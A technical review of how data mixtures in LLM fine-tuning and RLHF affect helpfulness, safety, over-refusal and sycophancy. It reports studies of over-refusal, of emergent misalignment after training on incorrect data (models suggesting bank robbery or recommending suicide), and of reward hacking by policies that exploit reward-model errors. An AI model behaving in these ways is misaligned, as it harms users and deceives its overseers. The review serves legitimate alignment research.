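$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i+k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i}+E_i,$$

where $N_i$ is the number of training tokens from that domain and $N$ is the total. The second term in the brackets converts data from other domains into an equivalent amount of data from this one, and $E_i$ is loss that no amount of data removes. After a few runs with more or less data from each domain, they fit the constants and calculate the weights that minimise the total loss for a larger budget. With instruction-following, mathematics and code as the domains, the resulting loss per domain was on average 0.66% above the best that a search over many mixtures found. The best weights changed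 with the budget, as Dong's results would suggest.

In the runs for a given domain, Li and colleagues hold the amount of other data constant, so $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ affect the predictions only through a single fixed number. The runs therefore can't show how help from other domains grows with scale, which must be known to extrapolate with the formula. The method also minimises a loss on reference answers, so it will tend to favour whichever source wrote them.

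*DYNAMIXSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the dataset weights during training. Its algorithm treats each of $K$ datasets as an option it can try more or less often.

1. Begin by sampling from the datasets in proportion to their size. Call these shares $p_k^{(0)}$, and give each dataset a score $Q_k=0$.
2. Every 50 training steps, draw a batch from each dataset, take a trial gradient step on it, record the relative fall in loss, and undo the step.
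3. Rescale these falls across the datasets to get rewards $r_k$, and update each score to $\alpha Q_k+(1-\alpha)r_k$. With $\alpha=0.95$ the scores change slowly.
4. Sample dataset $k$ with the new probability

$$p_k=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{p_k^{(0)}\,e^{\beta Q_k}}{\sum_j p_j^{(0)}\,e^{\beta Q_j}}+\frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The algorithm thus favours datasets that the model is currently learning from quickly. The last term guarantees each dataset a minimum share of about 1.6% when $\gamma=0.3$ and there are 19 datasets.

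On the 16 datasets of the Tülu 2 collection, this method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average over ten benchmarks from 50.00 with proportional sampling to 52.57. On the 19 datasets of Tülu 3, it raised the average from 61.55 to 63.11. Sampling equally from every dataset scored lower than both approaches, at 46.68 on Tülu 2 and 56.72 on Tülu 3. The method depends on including the original proportions in its formula. Without them, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 25.9 on the Tülu 2 data, below the 26.7 it reached with plain proportional sampling.

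The gains are averages over three runs and seem real, but they are small compared with the effect of replacing poor responses. Shin and colleagues put the extra training compute at 12.7%, but they count only one forward pass per dataset at each update. A trial gradient step also needs a backward pass and a second forward pass, which would bring the increase closer to 50%.

The weights apply to whole datasets, several of which mix human and model-written text, so they can't be used to recommend a share of human data. None of the ten benchmarks measures how the model handles harmful requests. An optimiser of this kind could therefore reduce the share of refusal examples and make the model less safe without changing the scores its developers watch.

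## Experiments that vary the share of safety examples in fine-tuning

Safety data for SFT mostly consists of harmful requests paired with refusals. To find out how much of it a model needs, an experimenter can fine-tune copies of the same model with different amounts, measure how much harmful answers decrease, and check for side effects such as over-refusal and lost general ability.

### A few hundred refusals added to Alpaca

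For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from a collection in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote each question as an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the responses. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca plus between 100 and 2,000 of the safety examples, which made up 0.5% to 9.1% of the training set.

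With no safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness, as scored by a model trained on human ratings, began to fall with only 100 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8% of the data) reduced it substantially, and the other two fine-tuned models followed a similar pattern.

Over-refusal also rose with the number of safety examples. Bianchi's group tested it on 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, and LLaMA 7B fine-tuned with 2,000 safety examples treated more than half of them as dangerous. With 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 points, which is too wide to identify the best number of safety examples. But much of the safety benefit had appeared by 1,000 examples, so the gain from adding another 1,000 doesn't seem worth the extra refusals.

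Adding safety examples hardly changed the model's general ability. Scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of the model without safety data, no matter how many safety examples were added. The AlpacaEval win rate went from 30.2% with no safety examples to 33.0% with 2,000, a difference within the noise for 300 prompts. This is partly because Bianchi's group added safety examples without removing any Alpaca examples. Most AlpacaEval requests also don't resemble harmful ones, so a model can refuse half of the XSTest prompts and lose little on AlpacaEval.

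The wording of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. An even mix of questions and instructions also worked better than questions alone. A developer who collects harmful requests in only one form may overestimate how much a given number of safety examples improves safety.

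The harmfulness scores need some caution because the scoring model, at first trained only on attempts to provoke harm, rated harmless answers to ordinary requests as harmful. After Bianchi's group retrained it with ordinary conversations, the scores still fell as the number of safety examples increased, and so did scores from OpenAI's moderation tool. But all the test requests were direct, so the experiment doesn't show how many examples a model needs to withstand a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its refusals.

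Lu and colleagues used the same recipe on newer models, with about 5% safety examples, and measured how often the models refused harmless requests. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B learned to refuse harmful requests reliably, but the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B responded safely to only 72% of them. Over-refusal varied widely by benchmark. Qwen2.5 7B answered 87% of the harmless requests in CoCoNot, 66% in XSTest and only 34% in OR-Bench. A share of about 5% seems enough to teach the two larger models to refuse harmful requests, but it can also cause serious over-refusal.

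### From no safety data to nothing else

In Bianchi's experiments, safety examples made up at most 9.1% of the fine-tuning data. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tested shares up to 100%, in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. They had a model generate the safety data, both new harmful prompts and safe completions, from red-team prompts, which people write to elicit harmful answers. For the general data, they translated 10,000 English prompts into the other languages.

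The researchers trained Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that its developers had not optimised for safety, on mixtures with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. The 15% mixture has one safety example for every five general ones, so the share is closer to 17%. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful. On 200 ordinary requests, it also judged whether it preferred them to the original model's answers. The table gives the change in harmful answers and the win rate, both relative to the original model and over all six languages.

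| Safety data | Harmful answers, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harmful answers, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −41.4% | 70.0% | −39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% | −56.6% | 67.4% | −54.7% | 71.0% |
| 100% | −64.4% | 64.8% | −68.2% | 75.0% |

General data alone, with no safety examples, cut harmful answers by about 40%, which was more than half of the largest reduction. This may be because its responses came from chat models that already wrote cautiously, as GPT-4's responses did when they made LLaMA less toxic. The 15% mixture achieved about two-thirds of the remaining reduction with SFT and about half with DPO, so returns diminish here too. Even when trained only on safety data, the SFT model gave more than a third as many harmful answers as the original.

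When the fine-tuning data went from no safety examples to only safety examples, the win rate on ordinary requests fell by 5.2 points with SFT and rose by 4.3 points with DPO. Both changes could be noise, because all six languages used the same 200 requests. The real downside may be over-refusal, which neither test was designed to detect.

Aakanksha's group also tried to avoid choosing a ratio. They trained one model on safety data and another on general data, then merged the two by interpolating between their parameters. With SFT, the merged model cut harmful answers by 58.2%, slightly more than the 15% mixture did, and had a clearly higher win rate of 72.6%. But they searched for good merging weights and tested only one mixing ratio for comparison, so a better ratio might have narrowed the gap.

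### Why models refuse harmless requests

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording. If every training example with that wording ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests that contain it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call this wording a refusal trigger and test whether it explains over-refusal.

One training request from Xue's group was about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. GPT-4o removed only the harmful intent, leaving a request about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office legally and securely. The group kept such a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. They also had GPT-4o write looser paraphrases. The loosest paraphrase of this request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

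They started with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which rarely refuses anything. The refusal rates below are for the whole set of triggers, including the filing-cabinet request.

| Training | Triggers refused | Loosest paraphrases refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Refusals only | 100% | 96.4% |
| Refusals (weight 0.2) and harmless examples (weight 0.8) | 71.4% | 45.4% |

The middle row isn't very informative, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. The last row is better evidence, because that model had also been trained on harmless requests with proper answers. It still refused most requests that shared wording with the harmful ones, though it refused fewer as the wording became less similar. Harmless chat requests that a model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than those it answered. This agrees with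 Lu's finding that harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes have similar gradients.

If shared wording is the problem, harmless examples should help most when they contain that wording. Xue's group compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers, keeping the harmful requests and refusals the same. These are the results for Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
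|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database requests refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless requests in JailbreakBench refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Hard harmless requests in OR-Bench refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests in SORRY-Bench answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth as much harmless data, but led to somewhat more harmful answers. The same pattern appeared with a Qwen model and in reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. In the reinforcement learning experiment, refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests rose from 10% to 67% with Alpaca but only to 18% with matched examples.

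The paper says that its method brought over-refusal below the level of the starting model, but none of its SFT results support this. SFT with matched examples was a large improvement over Alpaca, but Llama 3 still refused more than half of the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones.

The Alpaca column is also much worse than Bianchi's results would suggest. The model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, whereas Bianchi's models, trained on nearly as much Alpaca data, kept their general scores. The difference may be due to weighting. Bianchi's group pooled the examples, while Xue's gave the harmful and harmless losses separate weights, so a few hundred refusals could have counted for much more than their share of the examples. If so, Alpaca may be a better source of harmless data than this comparison indicates, at least when refusals are a small part of the effective mixture.

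Another test varied only how closely the harmless examples matched the harmful ones. When Xue's group built the harmless examples from paraphrases that dropped one detail, the refusal rate on ordinary chat requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, and looser paraphrases brought it to 60.3%. Their explanation predicts an increase, but the size of the first jump is suspicious because dropping a word such as "legally" hardly changes a request, and they don't report repeating the runs.

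Lu and colleagues had less success when they added XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, to their SFT data. Qwen2.5 7B then answered 53% of OR-Bench's requests, up from 34%, but Llama 3 8B stayed at 59% and Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 72% to 69%. The three models answered only 74% to 84% of the XSTest prompts, even after training on them. These prompts may have helped so little because they were a small part of the mixture and weren't derived from the harmful requests in it.

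The same prompts worked better when used before SFT, in a separate stage that trained the model to represent harmful requests and harmless look-alikes differently. The three models then answered 71% to 85% of OR-Bench's requests, with little loss of safety. However, the extra stage lowered Llama 3 8B's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%.

For a developer who wants to stay with ordinary SFT, the practical lesson is to write a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with a helpful answer. A model seems to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless requests only if it is trained on examples from both sides, though an ideal model could treat every request separately and wouldn't need the counterparts.

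### Synthetic data against sycophancy

Safety data can also target behaviours other than refusal. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) addresses sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Google's PaLM 8B repeated users' opinions 26% more often after tuning on ordinary instruction data, possibly because the data had no examples teaching it that an opinion in a prompt isn't an instruction.

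Wei's group built their examples from 17 public datasets of labeled text. In their template, a fictional professor agrees or disagrees with a claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the model is then asked whether it agrees. The correct answer depends only on whether the claim is true. A program filled in the template and no model wrote the answers, so the examples are synthetic in a looser sense than usual.

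Wei's group first asked each model about the claims without the professor's opinion and dropped those it got wrong. If a model can't classify a claim correctly, training on that claim can't teach it to answer from its own knowledge instead of following the user's opinion, and it may learn to answer at random. The 62-billion-parameter model became nearly perfect on false addition statements when they dropped all the claims it got wrong, but behaved erratically when they dropped none.

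The main mixture contained five synthetic examples for every ordinary one, and training lasted only 1,000 steps. After training, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have no single correct answer. Before training, the larger models tended to agree with false addition statements such as 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user did. Afterwards, they almost always disagreed. The 8-billion-parameter model instead agreed with every false statement, so the method may need a model that can reliably answer correctly.

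The best share of synthetic data depended on the test. On the addition statements, 16% was enough for the larger models, and more made little difference until Wei's group removed all the ordinary instruction data, when behaviour changed again. On the opinion questions, sycophancy kept falling as the synthetic share rose to 100%. Wei's group recommends keeping a small amount of ordinary data in the mixture because that works on both tests, though the evidence that this data is necessary comes only from the addition test.

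With the five-to-one mixture, scores on two broad benchmarks changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 points. Continuing with ordinary instruction data alone lowered them by as much as 3.6 points, so the synthetic data did no visible damage. After about 1,000 steps, though, the models gradually became more sycophantic again on the opinion questions.

### When general scores barely respond to the ratio

Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on mixtures of moral-judgement examples and Tülu 3's SFT data, using a wide range of ratios. To create the 421,662 moral-judgement examples, they combined three datasets of human moral judgements, trained a small classifier to fill in missing labels, and had GPT-5.2 write templates that turn the records into instructions and responses.

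The average score on ten general benchmarks was between 70.8 and 71.2 at every ratio, including training on moral examples alone, compared with 68.5 for the untuned model. Zeng and Mai conclude that a model this small benefits mainly from instruction tuning itself, not from what the instructions are about.

But the general benchmarks may be insensitive to the ratio. The model trained only on moral examples couldn't produce answers in the format that the moral evaluation required, so it had evidently lost, or never acquired, some ability to follow instructions. Its general average didn't reflect this, because all the general benchmarks are question-answering tests with fixed options, which a model can pass without writing anything useful. Bianchi's group relied partly on similar benchmarks, so their flat scores are weaker evidence than they appear that helpfulness was unharmed.

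The moral evaluation measured whether a model's choice between two actions matched the values it had endorsed. Agreement, measured as an F1 score, was 0.8485 with no moral data, peaked at 0.8521 with 10%, and fell to 0.8378 with 70%. Zeng and Mai tested each ratio only once and call these results preliminary. The gain at 10% is almost certainly too small to matter, and consistency between stated values and choices is not the same as giving safe answers.

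### Ordinary data can weaken refusals

Most of these experiments started from models with little or no safety training. Developers and their customers also fine-tune models that already refuse harmful requests, and leaving out safety examples may make those models less safe. Qi, Zeng and their colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions can weaken its refusals. This is to be expected, because if the new data contain no harmful requests, nothing in the SFT loss preserves the old refusals, while every update changes the parameters that produce them.

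In Aakanksha's experiment, by contrast, general data alone reduced harmful answers by about 40%. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning on ordinary data moves a model towards the level of caution in that data. Fine-tuning would then make a model safer if it started out less cautious than the data, and less safe if it started out more cautious.

Datasets also differ in how cautious their responses are. Bianchi and colleagues tested Guanaco, a model fine-tuned on part of the human-written OpenAssistant data. It responded unsafely to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for LLaMA trained on Alpaca. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAssistant's volunteers had evidently written some refusals. Developers should therefore check a general dataset for harmful requests and refusals before deciding how many safety examples to add.

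Human-written data doesn't guarantee safety either. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and gave some malicious or unethical answers after 5 to 10 training steps on harmless human-written datasets. An internal version of GPT-4o without safety training already sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and it did so more often after fine-tuning on harmless human data. Wang and colleagues describe both experiments as preliminary, and broad misbehaviour appeared only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model already misbehaved.

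### Incorrect answers that cause broader misbehaviour

The main experiments by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI use deliberately incorrect data. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI group looked for the same effect in other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect responses.

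The fine-tuned models were tested on 44 prompts. Training on any of the incorrect datasets led to some responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, while training on the correct datasets led to none. For instance, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly incorrect advice did slightly more damage than obviously incorrect advice, and a reviewer is more likely to miss it. Earlier safety training made little difference to the result of supervised fine-tuning.

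To find what share of incorrect examples causes this, the OpenAI group varied the share while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Broad misbehaviour appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. As the paper points out, smaller shares aren't necessarily safe. The thresholds depend on how often a model must misbehave for a 44-prompt test to detect it, and earlier work on data poisoning had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

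The thresholds also apply only to behaviour outside the subject of the training data. By the blend formula, an ideal model trained on 10% wrong health advice gives wrong health advice about 10% of the time. So the model should start giving worse answers within that subject from the first bad examples, long before the damage spreads to other subjects.

The researchers also examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Its activity had already risen substantially with only 5% incorrect data, when the test still found no misbehaviour. When the researchers strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model misbehaved, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned models,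 those models behaved better, so the feature probably helps cause the misbehaviour.

One explanation is that pretraining teaches the model many kinds of characters, including some who give bad advice. Strengthening such a character lowers the SFT loss by making the incorrect responses more probable, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. A reinforcement learning experiment supports this explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded it for incorrect answers, even though it wasn't trained to imitate a malicious model's responses.

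It is less clear how far this applies to accidental errors in synthetic data. In the sample Wang, Kordi and their colleagues checked for Self-Instruct, 42% of the outputs were unacceptable, which would be above the threshold for health advice if every error counted equally, but they probably don't. The OpenAI group had GPT-4o write wrong answers on purpose, so a consistently bad adviser would explain them well, whereas random slips don't suggest any particular character. A teacher model's systematic errors might be closer to the dangerous kind, but the experiment doesn't test them.

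The effect was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code GPT-4o model for 35 steps, with four correct code examples per step, reduced misaligned responses to 0.1%. The same number of steps with correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on correct code, so a model can score well on general questions and still have the original fault. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training.

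## Experiments that change which subjects the RLHF prompts cover

Preference datasets usually combine prompts, answers and judgements, so a developer who replaces one dataset with another changes all three. With PPO or GRPO, the developer can change the prompts alone by keeping the same starting policy and reward model, training once on each set of RL prompts, and comparing the results. The comparison measures effects that the formula for an ideal policy leaves out, mainly spillover between prompts and errors in the reward model.

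### Maths prompts with four reward models

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 2. It solved 46% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. They trained four reward models, using two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters) and two datasets. The smaller dataset was UltraFeedback, 60,908 comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings of answers from various models. The larger had about 260,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and five other collections, including 6,949 pairs of right and wrong maths solutions.

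With each reward model, they ran PPO on three sets of prompts. The first came from GSM8K's training problems. For the second, they used a 70-billion-parameter model to tag requests from UltraFeedback, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M by topic, then kept those tagged as maths with the fewest other tags. The third was 20,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback, which covers many subjects.

With the GSM8K prompts, both 70-billion-parameter reward models produced large gains, and the best policy solved 62% of the test problems. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse with either set of maths prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts. Even two stronger reward models, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the mix and the 70-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, did poorly with the tagged maths requests.

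The rise from 46% to 62% overstates what the maths prompts contributed. With the full UltraFeedback set of about 61,000 prompts, the best policy reached 58%, so general prompts could produce 12 of the 16 points. This is probably because PPO made the models write out their reasoning step by step much more often, which they can learn from many kinds of prompt. Even the remaining 4 points come from the most favourable case, in which the training prompts have the same source and format as the test.

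The comparison between large and small reward models is also flawed, because Ivison's group used a weaker KL penalty with the large ones (0.0325 against 0.05). They had a good reason, since weakening the penalty hurt overall performance with the small reward model they tested, but some of the difference in results may come from the penalty.

### How well each reward model judged maths

A separate test measured how well the reward models recognised correct answers without any reinforcement learning. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each GSM8K problem, and each reward model picked one. The table also gives each reward model's reasoning score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, and the GSM8K accuracy of the policy trained with PPO on general prompts.

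| Reward model | Accuracy of the picked answers | RewardBench, reasoning | Accuracy after PPO on UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 65.0 | 53.0% |
| 13B, mix | 60.5% | 78.1 | 51.0% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0% | 74.8 | 58.0% |
| 70B, mix | 67.5% | 65.9 | 51.5% |

The two large reward models were the best at picking correct answers, and they were also the ones with which the GSM8K prompts helped. This suggests that a prompt helps only if the reward model can tell good answers to it from bad ones. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on the mix picked correct answers most often, but PPO with this model and general prompts reached only 51.5%, so the model's ability apparently helped only when the prompts were about maths.

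However, the small UltraFeedback reward model also did much better than the starting model's 46% when it picked from 16 answers, and maths prompts still worked badly with it. Picking from a fixed set is easier than scoring answers during PPO, which keeps changing the policy to raise the score. The policy therefore comes to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as the policies in Gao's experiments did.

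The effect of longer training varies by subject. Ivison's group trained a policy for three passes through the UltraFeedback prompts with the large UltraFeedback reward model. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose for all three passes, but its GSM8K accuracy peaked after one. Its score on IFEval, which checks explicit constraints such as a minimum number of words, peaked after half a pass. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval, so it is unsurprising that the AlpacaEval score rose for longest.

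RewardBench poorly predicted which reward models could use maths prompts. It ranked the small model trained on the mix first for reasoning and the large one near the bottom, possibly because its reasoning questions are mostly about code. Developers should check whether a reward model covers a subject by testing it on answers to prompts from that subject, preferably answers from a policy already trained against it.

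### Adding maths and coding prompts to a general set

Targeted prompts might still be useful as part of a broad set. To test this, Ivison's group added 20,000 maths and 20,000 coding requests to the UltraFeedback prompts, then drew a random sample the same size as the original set. About 40% of the sample would have been new requests. The overall score is an average over six benchmark categories.

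| Reward model | GSM8K, general → mixed prompts | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| 13B, mix | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, mix | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

The overall score fell slightly with every reward model, and neither maths nor coding improved consistently. Using all the prompts, without cutting the set back to its original size, didn't help either. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough. That is plausible, but the new maths prompts were also the kind that had worked poorly in the first experiment. Ivison and colleagues did not test GSM8K's training problems as part of a general set, which might have worked better.

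The same change had a much larger effect when Ivison's group started from a different model, Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on the Tülu 2 data. They ran PPO with the large UltraFeedback reward model, on both general and mixed prompts.

| Category | Before PPO | General prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 58.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| Reasoning | 58.6 | 60.8 | 40.6 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 55.0 | 48.2 |
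| Truthfulness | 59.2 | 72.8 | 62.4 |
| Safety | 92.8 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| Instruction following | 42.6 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 65.8 | 58.9 |

The mixed prompts left the model worse than before PPO. Lower reasoning scores account for about half the difference between the two PPO runs, and coding scores fell too, although the added prompts were meant to improve both. The paper's text says only that mixed prompts didn't improve performance and doesn't discuss the drop.

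One possible cause is that the reward model, built on Llama 2, couldn't judge the maths answers of a newer policy. Another is a change in format. The GSM8K test takes the last number in a response as the answer, and the other reasoning test looks for a set phrase, so a policy that had started to end its answers differently would lose many points without reasoning any worse. The run may also have gone wrong, since Ivison's group saw PPO collapse occasionally when they trained for longer. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the same reward model and the same type of prompt mix lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so a developer probably shouldn't expect a 7-point drop from adding maths prompts, but the drop is a good reason to check each category after changing the prompts.

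### Prompts the reward model has seen before

If the goal is reliable scores, prompts from the reward model's own training data should be a safe choice. In *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with logic puzzles.

Their program builds each puzzle backwards from a conclusion such as "All S are P". It replaces the conclusion with two premises that together imply it and share a new middle term, then does the same to one of the premises, repeating this until the puzzle needs the required number of steps. The terms are Greek letters or invented nouns, so a model can't rely on common sense. Because the program generates the middle terms, it can also score an answer by how many of them the reasoning correctly eliminates.

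Li and colleagues trained a reward model on about 270,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and 15,000 pairs of puzzle answers. They then ran PPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts and different sets of puzzles. The first row is a baseline with no puzzles in the reward model's data or the RL prompts.

| Puzzles among the RL prompts | Correct conclusions on new puzzles | Average on five other logic tests |
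|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| The 6,587 from the reward model's data | 69.8% | 49.1% |
| 6,587 drawn from a pool of 20,000 | 67.6% | 47.8% |
| All 20,000 | 75.9% | 42.3% |

The familiar puzzles gave slightly better results than the replacements. The researchers suggest this is because the reward model scores answers to familiar puzzles more accurately. But the replacements did better on three of the five other tests. The pool of 20,000 also seems to include the original puzzles. If so, about a third of the replacements weren't new, which would make any real advantage of familiar prompts look smaller than it is.

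The last row is more informative because about 13,400 of those puzzles were new to the reward model, yet they raised the score on the same kind of puzzle by 6 points. A reward model can therefore work on prompts outside its training data, as long as they are similar enough to that data.

The extra puzzles lowered performance on the other logic tests by almost 7 points. Li's group blames overfitting to the puzzle format, but a model that had overfitted to the format should have lost more on the tests least like the puzzles. Instead, nearly all of the loss came from ProntoQA and LogicalDeduction, which the group describes as the most similar to its puzzles, while the score on FOLIO, a less similar test, rose by 3 points. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to add as many prompts on a subject as one can generate just because the reward model judges that subject well.

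*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that unfamiliar prompts also caused problems in training larger models, Nvidia's reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. RLHF often became unstable or collapsed when the prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the developers took their RL prompts from that data. The reward model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on 82,000 comparisons.

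They also removed prompts about maths and competitive programming from that set, because verifiers could score those subjects more reliably in later stages. In early experiments, leaving the maths prompts in lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%. This is a small loss on a test of 30 problems, and Wang and colleagues give no details of the runs. If the loss is real, it suggests that training on prompts can hurt even when the reward model is familiar with them. These maths prompts apparently came from the reward model's own data, and the model scored 98.4 on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

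RLHF on the remaining prompts improved maths and coding scores, even though they covered neither subject. Wang's group thinks this happened because the policy became less wordy and repetitive, which left it more room to reason within the length limit.

### Choosing among public prompt sets in 2026

In Amazon's *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test of several prompt sources with one reward model. They post-trained a 106-billion-parameter model, training it on maths and code with verifiers before a final stage of RLHF. They took candidate prompts from public preference datasets and used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

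With prompts from HelpSteer3, which covers a wide range of tasks, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex constraints and prompts for tasks with tools were also unsuitable, because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether an answer had met all the requirements. HH-RLHF is a collection of conversations in which people judged answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The full set noticeably damaged coding and instruction following, but a filtered version with 75,815 prompts worked.

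Training on this version raised the win rate on difficult Arena-Hard requests from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on the few other benchmarks that the researchers monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points. They give no figures for the prompt sets they rejected, so we can't tell how much worse those were. It is also a little puzzling that the filter removed examples with empty or otherwise broken responses, since RLHF used only the prompts. Perhaps conversations with broken responses tended to have poor prompts too.

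Before training, Chang and colleagues had the reward model score the existing answers in each dataset. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers was largest on HelpSteer3, at 6.7 points, and smallest on HH-RLHF, at 4.2. A developer using these figures would have chosen HelpSteer3. As with the picks from 16 answers, the reward model's performance on existing answers didn't predict how useful it would be for training a policy.

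The prompts alone also don't seem to explain the problem with HelpSteer3. Wang's group got good results when they included HelpSteer3 in the data for their reward model and drew their RL prompts from the same data. Their reward model was nine times as large as Amazon's. The two projects differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the results are consistent with the view that a prompt set's quality depends on the reward model it is used with.

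### Chat prompts compared with maths prompts

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest recent experiment, which is a harder test of the idea of reward-model coverage. In *Where and What to Reward?*, they started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and ran PPO with the same settings on 5,000 prompts from different sources. One 8-billion-parameter reward model scored all the responses. The maths prompts were competition problems, the web prompts were questions mainly from science and engineering, and the chat prompts came from UltraFeedback. A further run used half maths and half chat prompts.

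| RL prompts | Competition maths (MATH500) | Harder maths (AIME) | Coding (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The source of the prompts made almost no difference to maths scores. Chat prompts raised MATH500 scores as much as maths prompts did, and the 0.8-point gap on AIME is too small to mean much. The source mattered a great deal for open-ended conversation, where scores rose steadily as the prompts became more like those in the tests. The comparison between maths and chat prompts showed the same pattern on an 8-billion-parameter model.

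Yin's group also ran the maths prompts with a verifier that checked the final answers. This gave 79.8 on MATH500 and 14.3 on AIME, only slightly higher than with the reward model. So the reward model's inability to judge maths can't explain why maths prompts had no advantage. A prompt may need reliable scores to help, but the policy must also have something to learn from it that it wouldn't learn from other prompts.

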